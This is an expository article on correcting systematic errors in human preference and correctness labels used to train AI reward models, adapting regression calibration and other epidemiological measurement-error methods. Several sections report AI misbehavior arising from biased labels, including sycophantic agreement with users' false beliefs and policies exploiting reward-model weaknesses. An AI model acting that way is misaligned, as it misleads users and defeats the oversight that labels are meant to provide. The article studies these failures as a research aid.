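# Correcting systematic human labeling error with measurement error methods from epidemiology

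## Human labels in AI training and the vocabulary of measurement error

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments. People record which of two answers from a model is better, or whether a single answer is right, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approved. Some of these judgments are wrong. Collecting more judgments reduces the effect of scattered mistakes, but it does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The problem gets worse when the model is more accurate on a subject than the people judging its answers.

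Epidemiologists have long studied how diet, exercise and air pollution affect health, but they can seldom measure any of these well. They have therefore developed methods that estimate what a study would have found with better measurements. Regression calibration replaces an error-prone measurement with the expected true value, given that measurement and other known variables. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) adds known amounts of error, tracks how the result changes, and extrapolates back to no error. Both methods need information about the error, often from a validation subsample, a small part of the data for which investigators also obtain a better measurement. Whether such methods can correct the human judgments used in AI training depends on what kind of error those judgments contain and where in the analysis it occurs.

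### Preference labels and correctness labels

A human label is a supervisor's recorded judgment of a model output. The most common kind is a preference. In the usual arrangement, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a labeler converses with a model, sees two answers to the same prompt, and picks one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle; an eight-point scale leaves out the tie. In Anthropic's early work, labelers used an eight-point scale, and the developers reduced each rating to A or B before training. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the labeler only has to judge it better than the other one.

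The second kind of label is a verdict of correct or incorrect on a single answer, or sometimes on each step of a worked solution. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final result, so human verdicts matter most where no such check exists. AI judges now also do some of the labeling, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This data is expensive. A contract Lambert describes as small costs about $500,000 for weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good share of the early batches. Developers also want comparisons between outputs of the current model family because models differ in their tendencies, so a set of labels becomes less useful as the model changes.

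A preference label records which answer a person chose, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

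### From labels to a reward model and a policy

Developers rarely have enough labels to judge every output a model might produce, so they fit a reward model: a model trained on human labels to score outputs. For preferences the standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

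Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Developers do this by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all labeled pairs. Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B. A label that agrees has a loss of 0.13 and a label that disagrees has a loss of 2.13, so each disagreeing label has a strong effect on the scores. The formula allows for some chance disagreement, about 12 labels in 100 for a two-point lead. But it has no term for a labeler who favors long answers, so that kind of bias enters the scores as if it were quality.

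A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The language model condenses a prompt and an answer into a list of features (4,096 numbers for one well-known model of modest size). If the new last layer is linear, the score is a weighted sum of those features, and Liu and colleagues show that estimating the weights is a logistic regression. The predictors are the differences between the features of the two answers being compared, and the outcome is the label. Correctness labels also lead to a logistic regression, but the reward model predicts a yes or no for one answer at a time.

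The last step trains the policy, the model whose outputs are to earn high reward. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. The quantity it maximizes is

average reward − τ × (divergence of the policy from a reference model)

where the reference is normally the policy as it stood before this step, and τ sets how dearly the policy pays for drifting away from it. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: a policy free to drift can exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the preferences directly. They still start from the same labels.

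### When the model knows more than its supervisors

The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the Alignment Project, a research program of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the problem in a form that suits statistical treatment. A model's outputs have some quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time. Human raters, perhaps helped by AI assistants, judge the outputs, and their judgments steer the model's training even though the model has more expertise on the task than the raters or the assistants. For example, a rater may be unable to tell whether code runs properly by reading it, so somebody has to run it to find out. The agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error.

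The first assumption lets us speak of a true label, meaning the judgment that would be recorded if the output's real quality were known, and so treat a human label as a measurement that can be right or wrong. Epidemiologists make the same assumption when they suppose that a person has a real average salt intake, whether or not anyone can find out what it is. The assumption seems safe enough for code, medical advice or a mathematical argument, but it may not hold when the question is which of two poems is better. Where there is no true label, measurement error methods have nothing to correct toward.

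AISI treats the problem as one of mechanism design, and most of the subproblems it lists are about eliciting better judgments by letting raters confer, giving them more time, or letting them question the model. Weighting each judgment by the rater's confidence is the closest of its approaches to a statistical correction. Epidemiological methods correct judgments that have already been made, using some knowledge of how they go wrong.

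### Kinds of error

The simplest model of a bad measurement, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, write it, is

observation = truth + error

with errors that average zero. That describes random error. A person's blood pressure wanders from hour to hour, so one reading at a clinic misses the usual level, sometimes high and sometimes low, and the mean of many readings comes close to it. Systematic error survives the averaging. Someone who habitually leaves snacks out of a food diary will leave them out of the tenth diary as well. The nutrition reporting guideline *An Extension of the STROBE Statement for Observational Studies in Nutritional Epidemiology* draws the practical consequence: more days of food records reduce the day-to-day variation, while errors built into a questionnaire's format stay put however often people fill it in.

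Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, write systematic error as an extension of the simple model:

observation = ψ + θ × truth + error

Here ψ is a constant shift, and a θ other than 1 means that the size of the error depends on the true value, as when heavy eaters underreport more than light eaters. The remaining errors may also be correlated across repeated measurements of the same person. In this model, repeated measurements alone are not enough to estimate ψ, θ or that correlation. Similarly, labelers who all make the same systematic error will agree with one another, so comparing their labels will not reveal the error.

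Classical and Berkson error are two kinds of random error. In classical error, the measurement varies around the true value, as the clinic reading varies around usual blood pressure. Berkson error, in which the true value varies around the measurement, is common in air pollution research. Investigators often assign everyone in a district the reading from one fixed monitor, though each resident's real exposure is somewhat higher or lower. In a linear model, Berkson error in a predictor makes the estimated slope less precise but leaves it right on average, whereas classical error biases it. A training team would introduce something like Berkson error if it gave every prompt from one source that source's average difficulty.

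Blood pressure is a quantity. Many variables are categories, and a mistake about a category is misclassification: a medical record lists a smoker as a nonsmoker. Human labels, once reduced to A or B, or to correct or incorrect, can only err in this way. Two rates describe the errors in a verdict. The false-positive rate f is the share of truly bad outputs that the supervisor approves, and the false-negative rate m is the share of truly good outputs that the supervisor rejects. A binary label cannot follow the simple random model, because a good output can only lose by a mistake and a bad one can only gain. What it follows looks more like Keogh and White's systematic version. Code approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and do the same for the true label. The average human label is then

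f + (1 − f − m) × true label

so that f stands where ψ stood and 1 − f − m stands where θ stood. With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, supervisors approve 20 percent of bad outputs and 90 percent of good ones, and a true difference of 1 shows up in the labels as 0.7. That fraction, 1 − f − m, is the Youden index J, a measure borrowed from the evaluation of diagnostic tests.

All this assumes that f and m are the same for every kind of output, or in epidemiological terms, that the error is nondifferential. Epidemiologists call the factor under study the exposure and the health result the outcome. Error in measuring one is nondifferential if it does not depend on the true value of the other, and differential if it does. In the textbook example of differential error, people who have fallen ill may remember or report past exposures differently from people who are well, so the error in the exposure depends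 on the disease. Error in the outcome can also be differential, as when doctors in a drug trial know who received the drug and may rate those patients' recovery more generously. Labeling error is nondifferential when its probability depends only on the true label, and differential when it also depends on features of the item, such as length or a confident tone.

The drug trial can solve this problem by keeping the doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Labeling has no full equivalent. A developer can hide which model wrote an answer, but a labeler has to read the answer to judge it, and so sees every feature that might mislead. Van Smeden and colleagues also warn that cutting a continuous measurement into categories can turn nondifferential error into differential error. For example, a labeler's sense of the quality gap between two answers may be slightly noisy but otherwise fair.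 That noise can flip the recorded preference when the gap is small, but not when it is large. If small gaps are more common among long answers, the binary labels will err more often on long answers, even though the labeler never favored length.

### What random error does to a slope

The best-known result about measurement error concerns a single mismeasured predictor. Let X be the true exposure, let Y be an outcome that rises by β for each unit of X, and let W = X + ε be the measurement, with classical error ε. An analyst who regresses Y on W estimates the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. The error is unrelated to Y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains β × var(X). It does add to the variance, which becomes var(X) + var(ε). Hence

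estimated slope = β × reliability

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Reliability lies between 0 and 1, so the estimated slope shrinks toward zero, which epidemiologists call attenuation. Suppose usual blood pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 units, and single readings vary around each person's usual level with a standard deviation of 10. Reliability is then 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69, and the slope estimated from single readings will be about 69 percent of the true slope. Averaging four readings per person cuts the error variance to 25 and raises reliability to 0.90. Recruiting more people does not reduce the attenuation and, as van Smeden and colleagues stress, only makes the biased estimate more precise.

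Classical error in the only predictor of a linear relationship biases the estimate toward zero on average. Many epidemiologists have written as if all measurement error did this. But differential error can bias an estimate in either direction, and so can purely random error in several predictors or nondifferential error in a confounder, a third variable that the analyst tries to hold constant.

### Exposure and outcome in training data

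The logistic regression behind a reward model shows how the two vocabularies line up.

| Epidemiology | AI training |
|---|---|
| Exposure and other predictors | Features of the item (topic, length, tone, content) |
| Outcome | Label |
| Outcome as recorded | Human label |
| True outcome | True label |
| Gold-standard measurement | Reference label, which a validation study treats as true |
| Sensitivity, specificity | 1 − m, 1 − f |
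| Nondifferential misclassification of the outcome | Class-conditional noise |
| Differential misclassification of the outcome | Instance-dependent noise |

As the table shows, human labeling is unusual because the error is in the outcome. In a nutrition study, the uncertain measurement is what people ate, a predictor, while a cancer registry records the outcome reasonably well. With human labels, a computer can count the words in an answer accurately, but the label itself may be wrong. The attenuation formula therefore does not apply without changes. Noise in a *continuous* outcome would not bias the slope if it were unrelated to the predictors. Error in a binary label must depend on the true value, so its effect is different.

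Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, present regression calibration and SIMEX as adjustments for error in continuous covariates, that is, predictors measured on a scale. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that epidemiology emphasizes exposure error because many nutritional and toxic exposures are inherently hard to measure, and because the usual estimates are especially prone to bias when the exposure is wrong. Applying regression calibration or SIMEX to human labels therefore means using them for a purpose they were not mainly designed for.

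Epidemiologists don't use measurement error corrections very often either. In *Epidemiologic analyses with error-prone exposures*, Shaw, Deffner and colleagues (2018) surveyed current practice for STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on observational studies. They chose fields where measurements are well known to be poor. Of 51 papers that followed groups of people to relate diet to disease, 48 acknowledged measurement error, but only five adjusted for it, three of them merely by averaging repeated assessments. None of 30 comparable papers on physical activity made any adjustment. A separate search for diet papers that did correct for error found 27. Of these, 26 used regression calibration, including one that also used SIMEX. Fourteen of the 26 calibrated one self-report against another self-report or a food record, which is an unreliable standard of truth.

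Practice has since improved somewhat. Russell, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of practices of handling exposure measurement errors in modern epidemiology*, sampled 64 papers that three leading journals published in 2022. Eight included an attempt to quantify the effect of exposure error on their estimates, and 14 included sensitivity analyses, which calculate how far the result would move under assumed amounts of error. Another 24 mentioned the error but treated it as negligible without further investigation. Correction is difficult partly because it requires data about the error, which researchers have to plan to collect. Of the 51 diet papers that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, two included a substudy comparing the main instrument with a better one.

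## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Human labels are the outcome that the model learns to predict, so the effect of errors in them depends on the form of the label. Random error in a numerical rating mainly makes the model less precise. In a verdict or a preference, random error also shrinks the differences that the model learns. Error that favors some feature of the answers can reverse those differences.

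### Numerical ratings

Suppose labelers score answers from 1 to 10, and a developer fits a straight line that predicts the score from one feature, z. Each score is the true quality plus an error. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of z with the score, divided by the variance of z, and since covariances add,

estimated slope = true slope + Cov(z, error) / Var(z)

If the error is unrelated to z, the last term is zero, so the slope is right on average and the error only adds scatter. For example, if true quality varies around the line with a standard deviation of 1 point and the labelers' random error has a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance around the line rises from 1 to 3.25. The developer then needs 3.25 times as many ratings to estimate the slope as precisely.

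Labeling error that is correlated with a feature z shifts the fitted slope on z by Cov(z, error)/Var(z). For example, suppose z is 1 for the half of the answers written in a confident tone and 0 for the other half, and the confident answers are really half a point worse. Labelers overrate confident answers by 0.6 points and underrate the others by 0.6. Their errors average zero over the whole set, but Cov(z, error) is 0.3 and Var(z) is 0.25, so the slope shifts by 1.2, from −0.5 to +0.7, and the fitted model scores confident answers higher even though they are worse.

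Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, derive the same result for many predictors at once. Error that depends on the predictors adds a term to their coefficients, and error that depends on the true outcome rescales all the coefficients together. They also discuss using arrests as a proxy for crime. Police make more arrests in heavily policed neighborhoods, so adding the level of policing to a model of arrests may improve its fit to the arrest records but worsen its predictions of actual crime. A reward model uses thousands of features, any of which could have the same effect.

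Even highly accurate labels can bias a regression fitted to them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with machine-made labels that were 90 percent accurate. A regression on those labels had a bias of roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reports a real case, using 448,000 comments on news sites. A widely used toxicity classifier was 92 percent accurate against human annotations, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression with the classifier's output as the outcome, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the human annotations showed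 no such relationship.

### Verdicts of correct or incorrect

Let p(x) be the probability that an answer with features x is truly good. Under nondifferential error, the average human label is f + J × true label. Averaging this over all answers with features x gives the probability that the recorded label is 1:

P(recorded 1 | x) = f + J × p(x), where J = 1 − f − m

A flexible model with plenty of data learns this probability instead of p(x). For example, one kind of answer might be good 30 percent of the time and another 90 percent. With f still at 0.2 and m at 0.1, supervisors approve them 41 and 83 percent of the time, so the true difference of 60 points shrinks to 42. Even nondifferential error therefore shrinks the differences between kinds of answer, though it preserves their order as long as J is positive. When J is zero, approval is unrelated to quality, and when J is negative, supervisors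 approve the better kind of answer less often.

For many purposes, a model only needs to rank responses in the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a developer who uses rewards to find better responses can use any transformation of the true rewards that preserves their order. The correct order is not enough when a system uses a cutoff. With f = 0.4 and m = 0, the approval rate passes one half once p(x) passes about 0.17, so a system that released every answer with a better-than-even chance of approval would release some with about a five-in-six chance of being wrong.

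Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed the effect of J through policy training. In the algorithm they studied, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a checker marks each answer 1 or 0, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. If b is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

−(learning rate) × (J / σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

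where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, bad answers eventually die out, and noise mainly affects how long that takes. With J below zero they take over. The researchers trained a small language model on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

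This result is reassuring for nondifferential error, but it doesn't extend to an *average* J. If supervisors approve 90 percent of correct answers, 10 percent of clumsy wrong ones and 95 percent of polished wrong ones, J over all answers is close to 0.8 while polished wrong answers are rare. But polished wrong answers have the highest expected reward of the three, so the same kind of update will eventually favor them.

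Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the formula for error rates that vary by item:

P(recorded 1 | x) = f(x) + (1 − f(x) − m(x)) × p(x)

Some differential error is harmless for a simple yes-or-no decision. If, for each item, good and bad answers are equally likely to get the wrong label, and that chance is below one half, then any answer that is probably good still gets more approvals than rejections. The same kind of error can still change rankings. Suppose an answer on a hard topic, where 30 percent of labels are wrong, has a 90 percent chance of being good (p(x) = 0.9). It gets a 66 percent approval rate. An answer with p(x) = 0.8 on an easy topic, where 5 percent of labels are wrong, gets 77 percent and so ranks higher.

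The order does stay the same if, roughly, error rates are highest where the truth is most uncertain and fall as cases become clearer. Menon and colleagues consider that a reasonable description of human annotators, who err more on harder items. It seems a poor description of a supervisor facing a persuasive expert, because the supervisor may accept an answer that is plainly wrong to anyone who knows the subject.

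### Preferences and the learned reward gap

Reward models trained on preferences learn gaps between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the recorded preference probabilities whenever some set of scores can produce them, whatever process generated the labels. For a single pair, the learned gap between A's score and B's is therefore log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the recorded probability that A beats B.

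Suppose the true preference probability is 0.90, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and a random 20 percent of labels are flipped. Here f and m are both 0.2 and J is 0.6, so the recorded probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74. The learned gap is 1.05, less than half the true one. Other pairs shrink by different proportions:

| True probability | Recorded probability | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
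| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 20 percent of labels are flipped, no recorded probability can exceed 0.8, so no pair can show a gap above 1.39, however large the true gap is. The flips also keep the labels from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, the recorded gaps are 1.05 for each pair but only 1.34 for A over C. No three scores can produce all of these gaps. Fitting therefore produces what Pukdee and colleagues describe as the closest Bradley–Terry model to the recorded preferences. If the three pairs are equally common, neighboring scores in that model are about 0.82 apart.

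Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the shrinkage by swapping random labels in a public preference dataset from Anthropic and training two reward models on the result. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33 percent were swapped for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts halving at 19 percent for a pair with a true probability of 0.90. The usual check, the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were swapped, because random swaps shrink gaps long before they reverse any.

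A developer can compensate for random flips with more labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 percent of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The study's explanation is that it takes more samples to average out the noise.

Wu also tried non-random swaps. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is compatible with Menon and colleagues' result that errors on close calls are benign, because that result requires the two error rates for any item to sum to less than one. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, so the condition did not hold.

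### When supervisors favor the wrong answer

Suppose supervisors compare correct answers with wrong ones that sound more confident, and choose the wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The learned gap in favor of the correct answer is then log(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41, when it should be positive.

More data makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 100 labels on such pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.81 to −0.01, and a careful analyst might still suspect chance. With 10,000 labels, it runs from −0.45 to −0.37. Overall accuracy may also fail to reveal the error. If such pairs make up a tenth of the data and supervisors are right on 90 percent of the others, 85 percent of all labels are correct.

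Policy training can turn a modest gap into a large change in behavior. At the optimum of the objective that weighs reward against divergence from the reference model, a gap multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/τ). With τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 in favor of the confident wrong answer makes its odds 58 times higher than in the reference model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a much weaker bias. It offers the untested hypothesis that stressful working conditions might push many raters' preferences the same way. A shift in the recorded probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds only 0.12 to the gap, but at τ = 0.1 that multiplies the odds by more than three.

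*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a bias toward answers that agree with a user's false belief. It assumes unlimited data and preferences that the reward model can fit exactly. Under those assumptions, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one is above zero. This average can be negative even if raters favor agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, the average is negative and the reward favors correction.

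They then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model's output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the learned gap determines the direction of the change.

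In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) gave sixty simulated annotators a bias of about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale toward answers signed with certain kinds of names. The policy used favored and unfavored signatures equally often before training. After direct preference optimization, it used favored ones with probability 0.96.

### Why labels alone cannot reveal the bias

Ferrara and colleagues knew the signatures were irrelevant because they had added them. A developer who finds that people prefer confident answers doesn't know whether confidence is irrelevant. People may be right to value it, since it often goes with expertise, or they may be misled by it.

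It is impossible to tell from labels alone whether a feature z makes answers better or labelers merely overrate answers that have it. In one hypothetical world, z adds one point to an answer's true quality and labelers judge it correctly. In another, z adds nothing, but every labeler overrates answers with z by one point. The worlds are otherwise identical. The quality gap that labelers perceive between two answers is the true gap plus the bias, and this sum is the same in both worlds for every pair. The probability of every possible label is therefore also the same, so collecting more labels doesn't help. A method that uses only the labels will produce the same reward model in both worlds, and that model will be wrong in at least one of them.

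Disagreement among annotators reveals part of their bias. Ferrara and colleagues proved that if annotators have enough comparisons in common, their votes determine the differences between their biases but not the average. Suppose the votes are consistent with length being worth nothing and two annotators having biases of 0.5 and 1.5 points toward long answers. The same votes are equally consistent with length being worth one point and the biases being −0.5 and 0.5.

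Verdicts have the same problem even when the error is nondifferential. If supervisors approve 55 percent of some kind of answer and make no mistakes, 55 percent of those answers are good. If they instead approve every good answer and 40 percent of bad ones, only (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 25 percent, are good. The approval rate alone can't show which case holds. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) both reach this conclusion for classification in general. The size of a reward gap is also ambiguous, since a recorded preference probability of 0.74 fits both a true gap of 1.05 with no flipped labels and a true gap of 2.20 with 20 percent flipped.

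Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior need not be the right one. They treat behavior as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns those wants into actions. Any behavior is then compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. The theory that people want the opposite of what we suppose, and systematically act against it, is about as simple as the sensible theory. The theory that people want to do exactly what they do, and never err, is simpler than either. They allow that we can still make sensible inferences about people's values, but only with assumptions that observation cannot supply.

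Watching people for longer doesn't solve this problem. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, but misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. That user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed at different rates, given by the same formula, f + J × p. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is.

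### Information from outside the labels

Any correction for bias therefore needs information besides the labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) similarly concludes that when error varies by item, learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions. There are four main kinds of outside information.

If f and m are known and J isn't zero, the developer can solve the formula for the recorded label to get p(x). If the error is differential, the developer needs the rates for each relevant kind of item, because an overall error rate doesn't show whether the mistakes favor confident answers.

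**Replicates.** Several independent labels on the same item can reveal nondifferential error rates without any trusted label. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) puts the minimum at 2C − 1 labels per item for C categories, which is three for a verdict. Three labels are needed because there are three unknowns: f, m and the share of good answers. Two labels per item give only two independent facts, the share of items with no approvals and the share with one, because the remaining items must have two. A third label supplies the missing fact. The method also assumes that supervisors are right more often than chance, since otherwise good and bad could be swapped, and that labels are independent given the truth, which rules out errors that supervisors share.

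**Reference labels.** Comparing human labels with reference labels in a validation subsample gives f and m directly. If the subsample is large enough, it also gives them separately for confident and plain answers. The comparison works even if all supervisors share the same bias, as long as the reference labels don't share it.

A developer can also make structural assumptions, deciding in advance what counts as an error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes that people may hold false beliefs and overweight the near future, then infers their preferences and biases together from their actions in a simple simulated world. Even with these assumptions, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Ferrara and colleagues set the undetermined average bias by choosing how often the trained policy should show the attribute, either as often as the reference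 model does or at a stated target rate. They call this a normative decision, which the labels do not determine.

Experiments can supply some of this information. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can make an option fail repeatedly can detect confirmation bias, because an unbiased user abandons the option and a biased one explains the failures away. The same test can fail for a user who misperceives results at fixed rates. In labeling, a developer could measure the effect of tone by rewriting answers to sound more confident, without changing their content, and checking how much labelers' preferences change. To call that effect an error, the developer must still assume that tone adds nothing to an answer's quality.

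## Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each error-prone measurement with its expected true value and then repeats the original analysis. When the measurements are human labels, which are outcomes rather than predictors, the simplest replacement makes the bias worse. The correct replacement requires knowing most of what the model was supposed to learn in training.

### How the method works

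Let X be the true exposure, W its measurement, Z the other known variables, such as age, and Y the health outcome. The investigator wants the slope of Y on X with Z held constant. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. In a validation subsample, regress X on W and Z. The result is the calibration model, which gives X̂ = E(X | W, Z), the expected true exposure for someone with that measurement and those other characteristics.
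2. Use the calibration model to compute X̂ for everyone in the study.
3. Fit the outcome model with X̂ in place of X, keeping Z.
4. Widen the standard errors, because X̂ is itself an estimate.

Regression calibration doesn't always require the exact value of X in the subsample. A second measurement with purely random error also works, because that error averages out in the regression. If W itself has only random error, replicates of W are enough.

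X̂ is still wrong for most individuals, so it may seem odd that using it removes the bias. Suppose the outcome follows Y = α + βX + γZ + noise, and W tells us nothing about Y that X and Z don't already tell us. Averaging over everyone who shares the same W and Z gives

E(Y | W, Z) = α + β × E(X | W, Z) + γZ

so a regression of Y on X̂ and Z has the slope β. The true values scatter around X̂, which makes the remaining error Berkson error, and Berkson error in a predictor leaves a linear slope right on average. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* describes the same step as imputation: the 2019 paper treats X as a missing value and fills it in with its conditional mean.

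With purely random error, the calibration model usually shrinks each measurement toward the mean. If reliability is 0.6, a reading 20 units above the mean shrinks to 12 units above it. The outcomes haven't changed, so the same difference in outcome corresponds to a smaller difference in exposure, and the slope rises by a factor of 1/0.6.

### Blood pressure and kidney function

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) works through an example from an Australian maternity hospital, where midwives at the day clinic measured pregnant women's blood pressure every 30 minutes. The analysis relates systolic pressure to serum creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

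With one reading per woman and an adjustment for age, creatinine was 1.18 micromoles per liter higher for each additional 10 mmHg of blood pressure (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 2.23). The variance of a woman's blood pressure around her own average, estimated from four consecutive readings, was 48.3, which put the reliability of a single reading at 0.6. Regression calibration raised the slope to 2.04 (0.22 to 4.23), and SIMEX raised it to 1.67.

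Dividing 1.18 by 0.6 gives 1.97, not 2.04. Rounding may explain part of the gap, but the correction must also use the reliability among women of the same age. Age explains some of the real differences in blood pressure but none of the random error, so reliability is lower within an age group, here about 0.58.

The confidence interval grew along with the slope, so the larger slope is not stronger evidence that blood pressure matters. Multiplying the original limits by the same factor as the slope would give 0.24 to 3.86. The reported interval is wider than that, presumably because it also reflects uncertainty in the estimated error variance. In Nab and Groenwold's other example, which relates sodium intake to hypertension, reliability was only 0.4. The correction moved the odds ratio per gram from 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) to 1.12 (0.99 to 1.27), so the estimated effect grew, but the interval now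 extended below 1, the value for no effect.

The replicates also determine what the analysis treats as the true value. These readings spanned about two hours, so the analysis corrects toward a woman's average pressure during one clinic visit. If her pressure was unusually high that day, all four readings were probably high, and the correction can't adjust for it.

Standard software treats X̂ as an exact measurement, so it reports standard errors that are too small. Boe and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies of 2,500 people, 250 of whom also had a biomarker measurement. The software's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91.5 percent of the time. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which resamples people from the study with replacement and refits both the calibration model and the outcome model, a thousand times or more, to measure how much the slope varies. This raised coverage to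 95.4 percent. With a smaller validation subsample, the software's coverage would fall further below 95 percent.

### What the method requires

The derivation above assumed nondifferential error, meaning that W carries no information about Y beyond what X and Z provide. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* describes a study of visceral fat and insulin resistance in which regression calibration failed badly, probably because this assumption did not hold. Direct measurements of visceral fat put the association at 27 percent, and waist circumference, a cheap substitute, put it at 30 percent. Standard regression calibration with a randomly chosen validation subsample raised the waist circumference estimate to 67 percent. The subsample came from the same study, so the calibration model should have applied to the other participants. A likely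 explanation is that waist circumference predicts insulin resistance in ways that visceral fat does not, which would explain why the uncorrected estimate was not too small and why the method inflated it.

The calibration model must also hold in the main study, a requirement called transportability. This is usually a safe assumption when the validation subsample is a random part of that study. Hart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2015), in *Long-Term Ambient Residential Traffic–Related Exposures and Measurement Error–Adjusted Risk*, had to rely on outside data. They studied lung cancer in a Dutch cohort that enrolled people aged 55 to 69 in 1986, but their calibration data came from 47 nonsmoking adults in Utrecht who carried out personal air monitoring in 2004 and 2005. They call the assumption that the two groups are alike "empirically unverifiable". Boe and colleagues point out that even when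 an instrument makes the same errors in two populations, E(X | W, Z) will generally differ between them if the true exposures are distributed differently.

The calibration model must also have the correct form. If the outcome model uses the logarithm of potassium intake, the calibration model should predict the logarithm directly. Both models should normally contain the same other variables. In Boe and colleagues' simulation, the uncorrected estimate was 50 percent too small, and the correct procedure was off by 0.3 percent. Omitting one relevant variable from the calibration model left the estimate about 10 percent too small. Omitting it from the outcome model instead made the estimate 125 percent too large, much worse than no correction. So investigators can't build one calibration model for an exposure and reuse it in every study.

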